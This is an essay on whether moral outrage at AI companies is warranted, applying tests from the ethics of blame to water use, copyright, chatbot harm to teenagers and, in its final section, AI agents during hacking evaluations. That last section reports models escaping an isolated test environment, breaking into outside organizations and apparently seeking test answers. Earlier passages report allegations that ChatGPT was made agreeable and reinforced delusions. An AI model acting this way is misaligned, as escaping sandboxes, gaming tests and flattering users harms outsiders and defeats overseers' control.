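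Absolutists do seem to respond to some kinds of argument. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) reports that opposition to genetically engineered food "responds specifically to moral countering", which presumably means arguments that answer the moral objection. If so, a company that wants to win over the illustrator should ask artists for permission instead of telling her how many people enjoy AI art.

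Baron and Leshner came closest to separating the three meanings when they offered 50 people a longer list of answers about acts such as child labor and executing minors. In 38% of cases, people said they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. In 28%, they called the act wrong as a general rule but would allow exceptions if they were sure enough. In only 7%, they said that great enough benefits were imaginable but never occurred in the real world, so disbelief in the benefits was rare. Such disbelief is probably more common with AI, because many of the people promising the benefits are also selling the product.

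### When a refusal is right

Some of the moral views that people now hold most confidently involve refusing to weigh benefits. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors never told the men that they had syphilis and did not treat them for it, even after penicillin became available. The study produced little useful knowledge, but the main objection to it is that the doctors wronged the men, which would be true even if the study had led to a cure.

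The philosopher John Rawls made a similar point about slavery in 1958. Someone who weighs everyone's gains and losses may conclude that slavery is wrong because the slaves lose more than their owners gain. Rawls thought this was the right answer for the wrong reason, because the owners had no claim to those gains, so nobody should count them.

Few philosophers defend such rules without limit. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights restrict what people may do to each other even for a good cause, but he declined to say whether a right might give way to prevent a catastrophe. If testing a vaccine on one unwilling person were the only way to save a million lives, many people who condemn the Tuskegee study would hesitate to condemn the test. They would not hesitate if the test only made a vaccine cheaper, so in nearly every real case they refuse to weigh the benefits at all.

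Even people who judge acts only by their results can have good reason never to make exceptions to a moral rule. Baron and Leshner trace this argument to John Stuart Mill and say it applies when justified exceptions are rare and people are bad at recognizing them. Most political terrorists believe their cause justifies killing, and nearly all are wrong, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should distrust it. The same warning applies to the less extreme case of an executive who calculates that her company is justified in putting everyone at risk because it is more careful than its rivals.

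Inzlicht answers that absolute rules have also protected prejudice, as with the condemnation of homosexuality. Opposition to interracial marriage is another example. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A Virginia judge who had sentenced a couple for marrying wrote in 1965 that God had put the races on separate continents and did not intend them to mix. Because he based his objection on God's intent, evidence that such marriages were happy could not have persuaded him.

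This is a strong reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, since the judge presumably felt as sure as any abolitionist. It is a weaker reason to prefer weighing benefits, because people have also defended terrible things by weighing them. British merchants pointed to the profits of the slave trade, and the Tuskegee doctors could point to the value of medical knowledge. Inzlicht could say that they gave too little weight to the victims, but a defender of absolute rules can equally say that the judge had a bad rule. The abolitionist could name the people slavery wronged, whereas the judge could not name anyone the marriage wronged. Asking people only whether they would weigh the benefits doesn't reveal that difference.

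### What people consider when they judge uses of AI

People's judgements of particular uses of AI depend on more than risks and benefits. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes their study of 100 uses more fully. Each of the 589 participants was shown 12 uses, either all personal or all by organizations. For each use, they ticked whether it was risky, created benefit to someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, 6.01, and letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons had the lowest, 1.31.

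The share of people who ticked each quality predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses. With risk and benefit alone, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people were not simply weighing risks against benefits. Benefit mattered most for personal uses. For uses by organizations, unnaturalness and dishonesty mattered most, and benefit had no significant effect after the researchers controlled for the other four qualities. For example, 45% thought a company deliberately giving an AI false training data would benefit someone, but 95% called it dishonest, and its average acceptability rating was 1.50.

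The 91.4% figure is probably too high, since some people may call a use risky because they already disapprove of it. To allow for this, the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted each use and people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still substantial.

None of this conflicts much with the finding that people who moralize one use of AI tend to moralize the others, because that finding is about differences between people, not between uses. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so differences between people could account for much of the rest.

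Averages can also hide people who refuse to weigh anything. If 20 people out of 100 gave every use of AI a 1, and the other 80 gave a safe use a 6 and a risky one a 2, the averages would be 5 and 1.8. Risk would predict those averages very well even though a fifth of the people ignored it. So although the study is good evidence that the public doesn't react the same way to everything labelled "AI", it can't show that there are no absolutists. The researchers also didn't ask whether people would accept a use they had rejected if its risks disappeared.

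### What an absolute answer can show

A person's refusal to weigh benefits suggests that telling her about the benefits of AI will probably be a waste of time. It can also show that the reasons she gives don't match her view, as with some complaints about AI's water use. In that case she has given the wrong reason, but she may still have a good one.

Many of the most alarmed critics would not give an absolute answer. Someone who wants to stop AI companies because she thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction is weighing consequences, and she should relax if the chance turns out to be one in a billion. Findings that people ignore consequences can't discredit her anger. She may also object that nobody asked for her consent, which is more like a rule, but she can hold that view and still accept exceptions.

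An absolute view is easier to defend when it is narrow. The rule that nobody should make sexual images of a real person without their consent specifies both the wrong and the victim, and few people would want to weigh the benefits before accepting it. "AI is wrong" doesn't specify a wrong or a victim, and defending it as a rule would require a wrong that all AI has in common. It is hard to think of one that applies to both a chatbot trained on novels without permission and a program that reads the scans of patients who agreed to it. Someone who is equally absolute about both is probably expressing dislike or applying a good rule too broadly.

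## Tests for telling warranted outrage from mismoralized outrage

A person can hold a good rule, such as that nobody should endanger others without their consent, and still be angry at the wrong company, or far angrier at a company than its conduct deserves. Judging whether her anger is warranted therefore takes more than finding a principle behind it. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik, the ethicists who introduced the term *mismoralization*, worked out a procedure for making this judgment. They wrote about infectious disease, but they expected people to mismoralize new technologies too.

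### Checking the concepts and the facts

Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik compare mismoralization with misinformation. A false news report looks like any other until somebody checks it, and nobody can tell that people have mismoralized an issue just by seeing how angry they are. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik ask whether people should treat the issue as morally neutral, whereas psychologists ask whether people used to.

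Their procedure starts from what people say, think and do about the issue. The investigator then steps back and examines the moral concepts and arguments involved. An argument can fail at this stage on logic alone. More often, they think, the trouble lies in the facts, and it takes one of three forms:

- People lack some of the relevant facts.
- They rely on facts that are irrelevant.
- They misunderstand what caused what.

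If the moral judgement doesn't survive, the investigator tries to persuade people to drop it, which Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik call *de-moralization*.

All three failures occurred in the campaign against tuberculosis. If a seamstress caught the disease in a crowded New York tenement around 1900, her neighbors might not have known that most people who carry the infection have no symptoms and can't pass it on. They might have held her sex and poverty against her, because campaigners made women responsible for the health of the home and stereotyped the poor as dirty. They might also have blamed her habits for an illness caused largely by her housing.

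The fact about symptoms helps the seamstress less than the other two points do. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik use it to show that people exaggerate the danger from infected people in general. But if she is already coughing, her neighbors can learn very little from it about the danger from her.

### Knowledge and control

Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if she knew enough about what she was doing and had control over it. They are discussing COVID-19, but the seamstress illustrates both conditions.

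Before doctors learned that tuberculosis was contagious, a patient who coughed on her neighbors didn't know she was endangering them. By 1900 campaigners had warned patients of the danger. A patient could control whether she covered her mouth, but she couldn't afford a room with better air, and she might have lost her income if she had stayed at home. Her neighbors could fairly blame her for coughing in somebody's face but not for being ill. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik likewise accept that people may condemn someone who infects others on purpose.

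For COVID, they distinguish *surface control* from *deep control*. Someone who avoids bars and concerts has surface control, because she lowers her risk for a while. They think nobody has deep control, because the virus will never go away and almost everyone will eventually catch it. They conclude that nobody deserves blame for catching it.

A company that can't prevent something forever may still deserve blame for bringing it about sooner, because delay can matter a great deal. Someone who caught COVID in 2020, before there was a vaccine, was in more danger than someone who first caught it in 2022.

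### When a sound moral judgement does harm

Treating an issue as a moral one can do harm even when people are right to do it. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik mention ostracism, political division and *reactance*, in which people resist a message because they feel pressured. They cite research in which people with HIV showed strong reactance to stigma.

Laws against exposing others to HIV may have a sound moral basis, since exposing an unsuspecting partner can be a serious wrong, but their results could be terrible. Neimark reports in *Moral Shaming* that 35 American states still had such laws in 2022, some with a maximum sentence of life in prison, although doctors could treat the infection by then. A man who fears prosecution has a reason not to get tested, since he can't knowingly expose anyone if he doesn't know he is infected. If he avoids testing, he also goes untreated and may infect more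 people.

When the judgement itself is mistaken, the remedy is de-moralization. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik ask officials and journalists to avoid language that provokes anger or disgust, because a single exposure to it can affect people's attitudes for at least two weeks. They also warn against labels such as "anti-vaxxer", which people have applied even to scientists who support vaccination but worry about a particular side effect. Individuals should admit that they might be wrong, and can plan ahead, for example by deciding not to post an angry reply the next time they read about an unvaccinated person online, even if they can't help feeling angry.

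Methods for reducing outrage would work just as well on justified anger. A company that had poisoned a river would benefit if journalists avoided upsetting language and residents decided not to post angry replies. People should therefore use these methods only after somebody has shown that the moral charge is mistaken.

Kraaijeveld seems to favor restraint more generally. Among the propositions printed with his doctoral thesis, *On the Concept and Ethics of Vaccination for the Sake of Others* (2023), is the claim that moralizing pressing social issues will probably do more harm than good. (He is no enthusiast for AI, though. Another proposition predicts that widespread use of technologies like ChatGPT "will alienate us from ourselves".)

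### Weaknesses of the account

Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik define mismoralization as moralization that is "metaethically unjustified". In practice, people mismoralize an issue when they are wrong about ethics or wrong about the facts. The argument about tuberculosis, for example, relies on medical facts and on ordinary moral claims, such as that poverty is not a vice. It does not depend on metaethics in the usual sense, which is the study of what moral claims are, including whether there are any moral facts and how people could know them.

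The procedure is still useful as a checklist, but it can't settle a dispute between people with different basic values. A neighbor who believes God sends tuberculosis to punish sin will not agree that the seamstress did nothing to deserve it.

The verdict also depends heavily on the facts people start with. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik argue that people have mismoralized the refusal of COVID vaccines. Their main reason is that the vaccines "neither prevent infection nor transmission". Yet they concede that vaccination may make a person less likely to infect others "to some degree". Both statements can be true only if "prevent" means "prevent completely", and incomplete protection, such as that of a seat belt, can still be well worth having.

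Their argument depends on how much vaccination reduces the risk of infecting others, which they don't estimate. Suppose that an unvaccinated person has a 10% chance of infecting somebody frail over the winter. If vaccination lowers the chance to 9%, the difference can reasonably be compared with the small risks that people impose on each other every day. If vaccination lowers it to 4%, the comparison is much less convincing, especially since they accept that people should take reasonable precautions against infecting others.

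Some of their evidence doesn't help decide between these figures. They cite studies in which infected people had similar peak amounts of virus whether or not they were vaccinated, but that comparison leaves out everyone the vaccine protected from infection. They also cite a study that found no correlation between vaccination rates and infections across countries and American counties, but places with high vaccination rates may also test more people and so find more infections. Overlooking this would be a misunderstanding of causes by their own standard.

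Graso and Bardosh, in *Consequences of Covid 19 risk over-estimation*, similarly link blaming the unvaccinated to overestimating the risk of Covid. Someone who thinks the vaccines greatly reduced transmission could follow the same procedure just as carefully and reach the opposite verdict. People who apply it to AI will also reach opposite verdicts wherever they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

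A more basic problem is that Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik designed the account for people who fall ill. The seamstress didn't choose to have tuberculosis, but a company chooses what to make and when to sell it. The company is more like her landlord, who decided how many families to put in the building and whether the rooms had windows, and who kept the rent. Lack of control therefore excuses him from very little of the blame, though it excuses her from most of it.

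The knowledge condition is harder to apply to a landlord who never visits, because he can truthfully say that he didn't know how bad the air was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame says that ignorance seems to excuse people when it isn't their fault, but leaves open whether it also excuses them when it is. If it did, landlords could avoid blame by staying away from their buildings, and companies by never testing their products. So a fair test should be based on what they would have known if they had taken reasonable care.

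Blaming the sick or the injured can also protect companies. Neimark recalls that carmakers blamed crashes on bad drivers until the campaigner Ralph Nader pointed out that the companies were unwilling to pay for safety features. Richard Sackler, whose family owned the maker of the opioid OxyContin, wrote in an email that "Abusers aren't victims; they are the victimizers". People who blamed addicts had picked the wrong target. They needed to redirect their anger at the company, because calming down would have let it escape blame.

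### Whether anger fits and whether it helps

Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik argue against moralizing tuberculosis partly because the stigma keeps patients from seeking treatment. That is a strong reason to stop shaming patients, but it doesn't show that no patient ever did anything wrong.

In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson named the *moralistic fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that a feeling is inaccurate because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, discusses two of their examples. A widow's grief is fitting because her husband's death is a terrible loss, even if she has a duty to her children not to give way to it. Amusement at a sexist joke can also be fitting if the joke is funny, even if it is wrong to laugh.

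Whether anger at AI companies is warranted doesn't depend on its effects. If protests led the companies to hide their faults, people would have a reason to protest differently, but the faults would be no less serious. Useful effects don't show that anger is warranted either. Geoffrey Miller may be right that stigma would slow AI down, but that is no evidence that AI researchers are evil.

Yao thinks D'Arms and Jacobson went too far. She agrees that a feeling can be accurate even if it does harm or people have a duty not to feel it. But she thinks people must care about the right things to feel accurately, so a fault of character can make a feeling inaccurate. If a man is furious about his neighbor's work at an AI company and also envies her salary, his envy may well have made small faults look large to him.

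D'Arms and Jacobson give a counterexample to the idea that a virtuous person's feelings are always accurate. A brave soldier in a battle he must win may do best to feel no fear, although the danger is real. In practice, Yao's argument gives the envious man a good reason to look again at what his neighbor does, but he still has to look, because she might really be doing something terrible.

### How much anger a wrong deserves

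Fitting anger must also be in proportion to the wrong, as Srinivasan says. Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that the strength of a feeling includes how bad someone thinks a thing is and how much the feeling occupies his attention and drives what he does. In one of Mason's examples, Tony's fear is excessive even though he correctly sees that something is only mildly dangerous, because he can think of nothing else and is desperate to get away from it.

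A person could likewise agree that a misleading advertisement was a minor offense, then spend every evening for a month trying to get the company's staff fired. Too little feeling is also a mistake. Mason describes Beatrice, who recognizes that she has done something very wrong but hardly wants to make amends. Someone who sincerely believes that a company is gambling with everyone's life but is indifferent to it makes a similar mistake.

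A wrongdoer's later conduct also matters. The philosopher Angela Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thinks others may have no reason to blame someone who already reproaches herself and is trying to change. On this view, a company that admits a fault and repairs it deserves less anger than one that denies it.

People can easily lose their sense of proportion together online. Neimark describes what happened to Gregg Gonsalves, a Yale epidemiologist who had urged caution throughout the pandemic. When a colleague posted a photograph of him eating in a restaurant, strangers condemned his whole character over a single, perhaps careless, dinner, and one compared such behavior to Russian roulette. If 10,000 people each send a man one mildly rude message, none of them has overreacted much, but he has still received 10,000 rude messages. People should therefore consider how much criticism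 there already is before adding to it.

### Whom to blame, and who may do it

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that earthquakes and mosquitoes can cause damage without deserving blame, because they can't reflect on what they do or decide to do otherwise. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is probably more like the mosquito. If so, anger at "the AI" should be directed instead at someone who made a decision about it, and not at just anyone nearby. The caretaker who collected rent in the seamstress's building, for example, may have had no say over the windows.

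Philosophers also ask whether the critic is in a position to blame, which they call having *standing*. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, lists four conditions that others have proposed. The critic must not be a hypocrite, must not be involved in the wrong herself, must have good reason to think the accused is guilty, and must be dealing with something that is her business. A member of the public meets the last condition when she criticizes risks that AI companies impose on everybody, but usually not when she criticizes an engineer's family life.

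The landlord would lack standing to scold the seamstress for infecting the building. Her natural reply would be "You're involved in it yourself", which the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished from "Look who's talking", the reply to a critic who has done something similar. Cohen's example was a Nazi officer who condemns a subordinate for obeying an order the officer gave. The officer has no standing to condemn him, but everyone else may. A critic's lack of standing therefore doesn't clear the accused, and the seamstress's neighbors could still object if she coughed in their faces.

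Todd thinks involvement in a wrong disqualifies a critic only when it shows that she isn't committed to the value she appeals to. If so, a researcher who helped build a dangerous model can condemn it later, as long as she now takes the danger seriously. Giving up a well-paid job over it would be good evidence that she does. A critic who would have taken the same job for the same money has some reason to be humble, but the job may still be wrong to take.

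Some philosophers doubt that anyone loses the right to blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that "who are you to blame me?" may be a way of dodging the question. Yaure argues in *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* that the challenge can instead start a conversation that helps both sides understand the alleged wrong. Suppose a woman says that all use of AI is immoral but uses ChatGPT every day. Calling her a hypocrite achieves little, but asking her to explain might reveal a narrower objection, such as to training models on novels without permission, and that objection could be a good one.

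### Evidence and the willingness to change one's mind

A critic can blame the right target before having enough evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that being quick to anger is a fault when the evidence doesn't yet support the anger. Ordinary blame may not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal conviction does, but it requires more than rumor. Todd adds that it seems wrong to believe too readily that someone is guilty, even without saying so.

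A critic can have enough evidence for her outrage and still be unwilling to change her mind. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik recommend humility but give no test for it. One possible test is to ask the critic in advance what finding would make her less angry. The finding need not show a benefit. For the illustrator who objects to the use of art without permission, it would be proof that the artists had agreed.

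If no finding could change a person's anger at an AI company, other people can't learn anything about the company from that anger, because the person would be just as angry if the company were innocent. The person may still be right, but others would need separate evidence to know.

### Whether a feeling can be evidence

The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that some feelings deserve a lot of trust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), which he wrote against human cloning soon after the announcement of Dolly the sheep. He conceded that "Revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words.

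His examples included incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He thought nobody could give an argument adequate to the horror of these acts, and that this didn't count against the horror. He would presumably say that the people in Haidt's incest example, who couldn't explain their judgement, didn't need to. He put cloning in the same category and said that anyone who dismissed such widespread repugnance had to provide the arguments.

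McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, reply that Kass gives no way to tell repugnance at a wrong from repugnance at something strange. He accepted that surgeons are right to overcome their revulsion at cutting into a body, so he needed a reason to trust revulsion at cloning but not at surgery. People also disagree about what is repugnant. Kass has objected to people licking ice cream in public. In 1912 a member of the British Parliament called the conduct of militant suffragettes "little short of nauseating", and majorities have found interracial marriage repugnant.

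McConnell and Kennett also question his belief that cloning violates human nature. They argue that people have always changed how they live, and that something natural, such as cancer, isn't necessarily good.

McConnell and Kennett don't dismiss feelings altogether. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn mistakenly reasons that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but compassion stops him from doing wrong. McConnell and Kennett conclude that feelings can inform a moral judgement but can't justify it by themselves. Their view is more convincing than Kass's, because even Kass had to use reasons to decide which kinds of repugnance to trust.

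A feeling is weaker evidence that something is wrong the more often people have it about harmless things. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new technologies are seriously wrong, and that people feel repugnance at 16 of them. If they also feel it at 40 of the 80 harmless ones, then 16 of the 56 technologies they find repugnant are seriously wrong, so the feeling raises the probability only from 20% to about 29%. If they feel it at only four of the harmless ones, the probability rises to 80%, or 16 out of 20.

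These numbers are invented, but for new technologies the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because unfamiliar things often disturb people. Someone who feels revulsion at a chatbot that imitates a dead parent therefore has a reason to look for a victim or a broken promise. If she looks carefully and finds neither, her revulsion alone is not enough to condemn the company.

### Eight tests

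The table combines Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik's checks with the additions. An accusation that fails a test may still hold in a smaller form or against a different person. It is mismoralized only if no part of it holds against anyone. The table has no row for whether the anger does any good, because that affects how people should act on their anger, not whether the accused did wrong.

| Test | Question | What counts as failing | Effect on the moral charge |
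| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | If the facts were as the critic believes, would somebody have done wrong? | She can point only to something strange or unpleasant | Removes it |
| Facts | Are her facts true, relevant and reasonably complete, and does she have the causes right? | The charge depends on a false or irrelevant claim, or on the wrong cause | Removes it, or shrinks it if other grounds remain |
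| Knowledge | Did the accused know of the danger, or would reasonable care have revealed it? | Nobody in that position could have foreseen it | Removes blame for that harm, though not always the duty to help repair it |
| Control | Did the accused have a reasonable alternative? | There was none, or only a very costly one | Removes or shrinks it, and may redirect it to whoever took the alternatives away |
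| Target | Did the accused make the decision or help to shape it? | The accused only shares an employer, an industry or a label with those who did | Redirects it to those who decided |
| Proportion | Is the anger about as strong as the wrong is serious, allowing for any repair and for what others are already doing? | The critic wants far more punishment than the wrong deserves | Shrinks it to the size of the wrong |
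| Standing | Does the critic hold herself to the same standard, and did she stay out of the wrong? | She does the same thing without blaming herself, or helped to cause the wrong and still doesn't take it seriously | Redirects her attention to her own conduct, and leaves the charge for others to make |
| Openness | Could any finding make the critic less angry? | She is just as certain after losing every reason she gave | Shrinks the weight of her anger as evidence; the other tests decide the charge |

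## The tests applied to six accusations

People who make the same complaint about AI often mean different things by it. "AI wastes water" can mean that a chatbot query uses too much water, or that a data center is draining a town's supply. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, so it helps to separate the claims within each accusation before judging it.

### Data centers and water

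The broadest version of the charge is that data centers are draining whole states. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, gives a figure of 10.4 million acre-feet (about 3.4 trillion gallons), more than all the cities in California use.

Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) calls the critics' concerns "well-founded", but its figures are far lower. It estimates that American data centers directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. By one estimate, generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023. The total, about 230 billion gallons, is a fifteenth of the figure for the seven states. Not all of the water in that larger figure is used up, and some of it may be water that power plants take from a river and then return.

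Even 230 billion gallons is small for a country the size of the United States. The US Geological Survey estimated that Americans withdrew 322 billion gallons a day in 2015. At that rate, the country withdraws as much water in about 80 minutes as data centers use directly in a year, and it reaches the full 230 billion gallons in about 17 hours. Much of the water in the national figure returns to rivers, so a stricter comparison would make data centers' share look a few times bigger. The data center totals also include facilities that store photographs and stream films. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. Kumar and his colleagues' estimate is at least 30 times higher, which is still very little. The accusation that people waste scarce water by using a chatbot is therefore factually wrong.

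National totals are a poor guide to a particular town, though, because water is expensive to move. *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) reports that a large data center can use as much water in a day as a town of 50,000 people. That is like adding 1% to the population of a city of five million, or 50% to that of a county of 100,000.

James (2026), in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*, reports that two-thirds of 809 planned American data center projects are in areas short of water. Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026), in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, mapped 9,347 data centers worldwide and found that a quarter were in places with water scarcity for at least one month a year, and 6% in places with scarcity for nine months or more. Operators can't switch a data center off during a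 drought. City systems supply 97% of the water American data centers use, and the Water Foundation warns that households may have to pay for the extra pipes and pumps.

Google and Microsoft have promised to put back more water than they consume by 2030. Keeping that promise costs them money, but restoring a wetland in one state doesn't fill a reservoir in another. Companies have a reasonable alternative, because they can choose cooling systems that evaporate little or no water, although these usually need more electricity. They can also check which areas are short of water before they build. If a company puts an evaporative cooling system in a dry county, residents have good reason to be angry with the company and with the officials who approved the system.

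About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers, and even more oppose one in their own community, according to ABC News. That difference makes sense if the accusation of local harm is the stronger one, but it could also reflect the same reluctance people have to live near a landfill.

In California, the residents' best complaint may be about secrecy. Becker (2026) reports in *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much* that weak disclosure rules keep the public from knowing how much water the buildings use. A company that won't publish its water use can't fairly complain when its neighbors overestimate it. Meter readings for each building would settle most of these disputes by showing that complaints about water use are unfair to a data center that runs on recycled water but fair to one whose demand for drinking water peaks in August.

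### Training on artists' and authors' work

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief in October supporting the authors and publishers suing OpenAI. It argues that companies could have bought licenses for the work they trained on, and that "Knowingly Sourcing Pirated Materials" should count heavily against them. The companies reply that *fair use* covers training. This American rule lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes, such as criticism and parody. The companies say a model learns from books much as a person does.

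American courts had not settled the question as of November 5, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In June 2025, two judges in California sided with AI companies on training, but both limited their rulings to the evidence in front of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost mainly because they had little evidence that Meta's model hurt their sales, and the judge suggested that other authors might win.

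Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026.

On September 29 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI developer and former rival of Thomson Reuters in legal research. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing product, and the court rejected its fair use defense, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning also threatens the makers of chatbots and image generators. Mills goes further and says training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists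 or is emerging. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

An illustrator can be wronged by something legal, so her complaint doesn't depend entirely on the courts. Piracy is easier to judge. Anthropic knew where the files came from, and it had an alternative, since it later bought and scanned millions of printed books. The charge of piracy therefore passes the tests for Anthropic and any other company that did the same. But Anthropic has since paid about $3,000 for each title, 150 times the price of a $20 book, so authors who received the money have less reason to stay angry. The illustrator has received nothing, because the settlement covers only books.

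Training on work that a company obtained lawfully is much harder to judge. Nobody needs an artist's permission to look at her drawings and learn from them. She objects that the company used the drawings to build something that takes her customers. Photographers also took customers from portrait painters, and most people don't think this wronged the painters, but photographers didn't need the painters' portraits to do it.

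OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted work. That may be true, but it doesn't mean training without permission was the only option. By then OpenAI was already paying some news organizations for licenses. Millions of individual artists are harder to reach, but a company could at least let them refuse before it trains on their work.

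This part of the charge is still unresolved. It is probably stronger for an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator than for a novelist whose book was one of a million in the training data. Good evidence that artists lost commissions would strengthen it, and proof that they had agreed to the training would end it. A ruling against OpenAI would matter morally as well as legally, because a company that kept training the same way afterwards could no longer say it believed this was allowed. This part of the charge doesn't apply to a company that trains only on licensed work, even if people also call its product "AI art".

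### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Altman personally. The state's *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses them of trying to win an "AI arms race" despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. It blames the chatbot for encouraging suicides, helping mass shooters and getting minors addicted.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also call these harms foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading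 people about its safety testing.

OpenAI replies that no system is perfect but that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

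The average is a poor answer to the charge because the lawsuits are about teenagers who use ChatGPT for hours a day, and the average can be low even when some teenagers do. If 980 out of 1,000 teenagers use it for eight minutes a day and the other 20 use it for five hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

The states' list of tragedies can mislead people too. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans use ChatGPT, around 14,000 of them would die that way each year even if it had no effect. Someone's use of ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to their death, and their conversations with it are much better evidence.

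Adam's family alleges in their lawsuit that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal before he used it. All of these claims could be true. OpenAI also admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which a lonely teenager who treats a chatbot as a friend is likely to have.

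That admission supports the narrower charge that ChatGPT's protections were weakest for some of the people who most needed them. OpenAI could have interrupted or ended such conversations, and it has since added break reminders and parental controls. The charge is very serious if OpenAI's tests had revealed the weakness before Adam died. Even if they hadn't, the company deserves some blame, because a careful company would have tested long conversations before offering the product to teenagers.

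The new version for teenagers could reduce the blame if it works. Fortune notes that every allegation in the states' suits may date from before its release. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new version's protections don't work as intended, and wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they do.

The attorneys general also object to Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as replying, "we refuse to accept that." Yet Iowa, like everywhere else, accepts some road deaths in return for travel. The remark doesn't show that OpenAI did wrong, but it is no defense against the charge that OpenAI failed to prevent a harm it could easily have prevented.

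Some of the states' claims go much further than their evidence. Idaho alleges in its suit that OpenAI's recklessness has produced "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Even if that is true, logs of conversations with teenagers can't show it. Proving the charge against Altman personally requires records of what he decided. Florida says he chose which features to release, but has yet to prove it.

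The lawyers have a financial interest in the lawsuits. The Iowa Attorney General recommended paying outside lawyers a contingent fee, which they earn only if the state recovers money, and said no court had yet decided the claims. These are reasons to read the lawsuits as one side's case, but they don't clear OpenAI. The narrow charge probably passes the tests, and the wider ones remain unproven. OpenAI's internal test results would do the most to change either conclusion.

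### AI agents that got out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that AI agents had targeted outsiders during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

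Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement.

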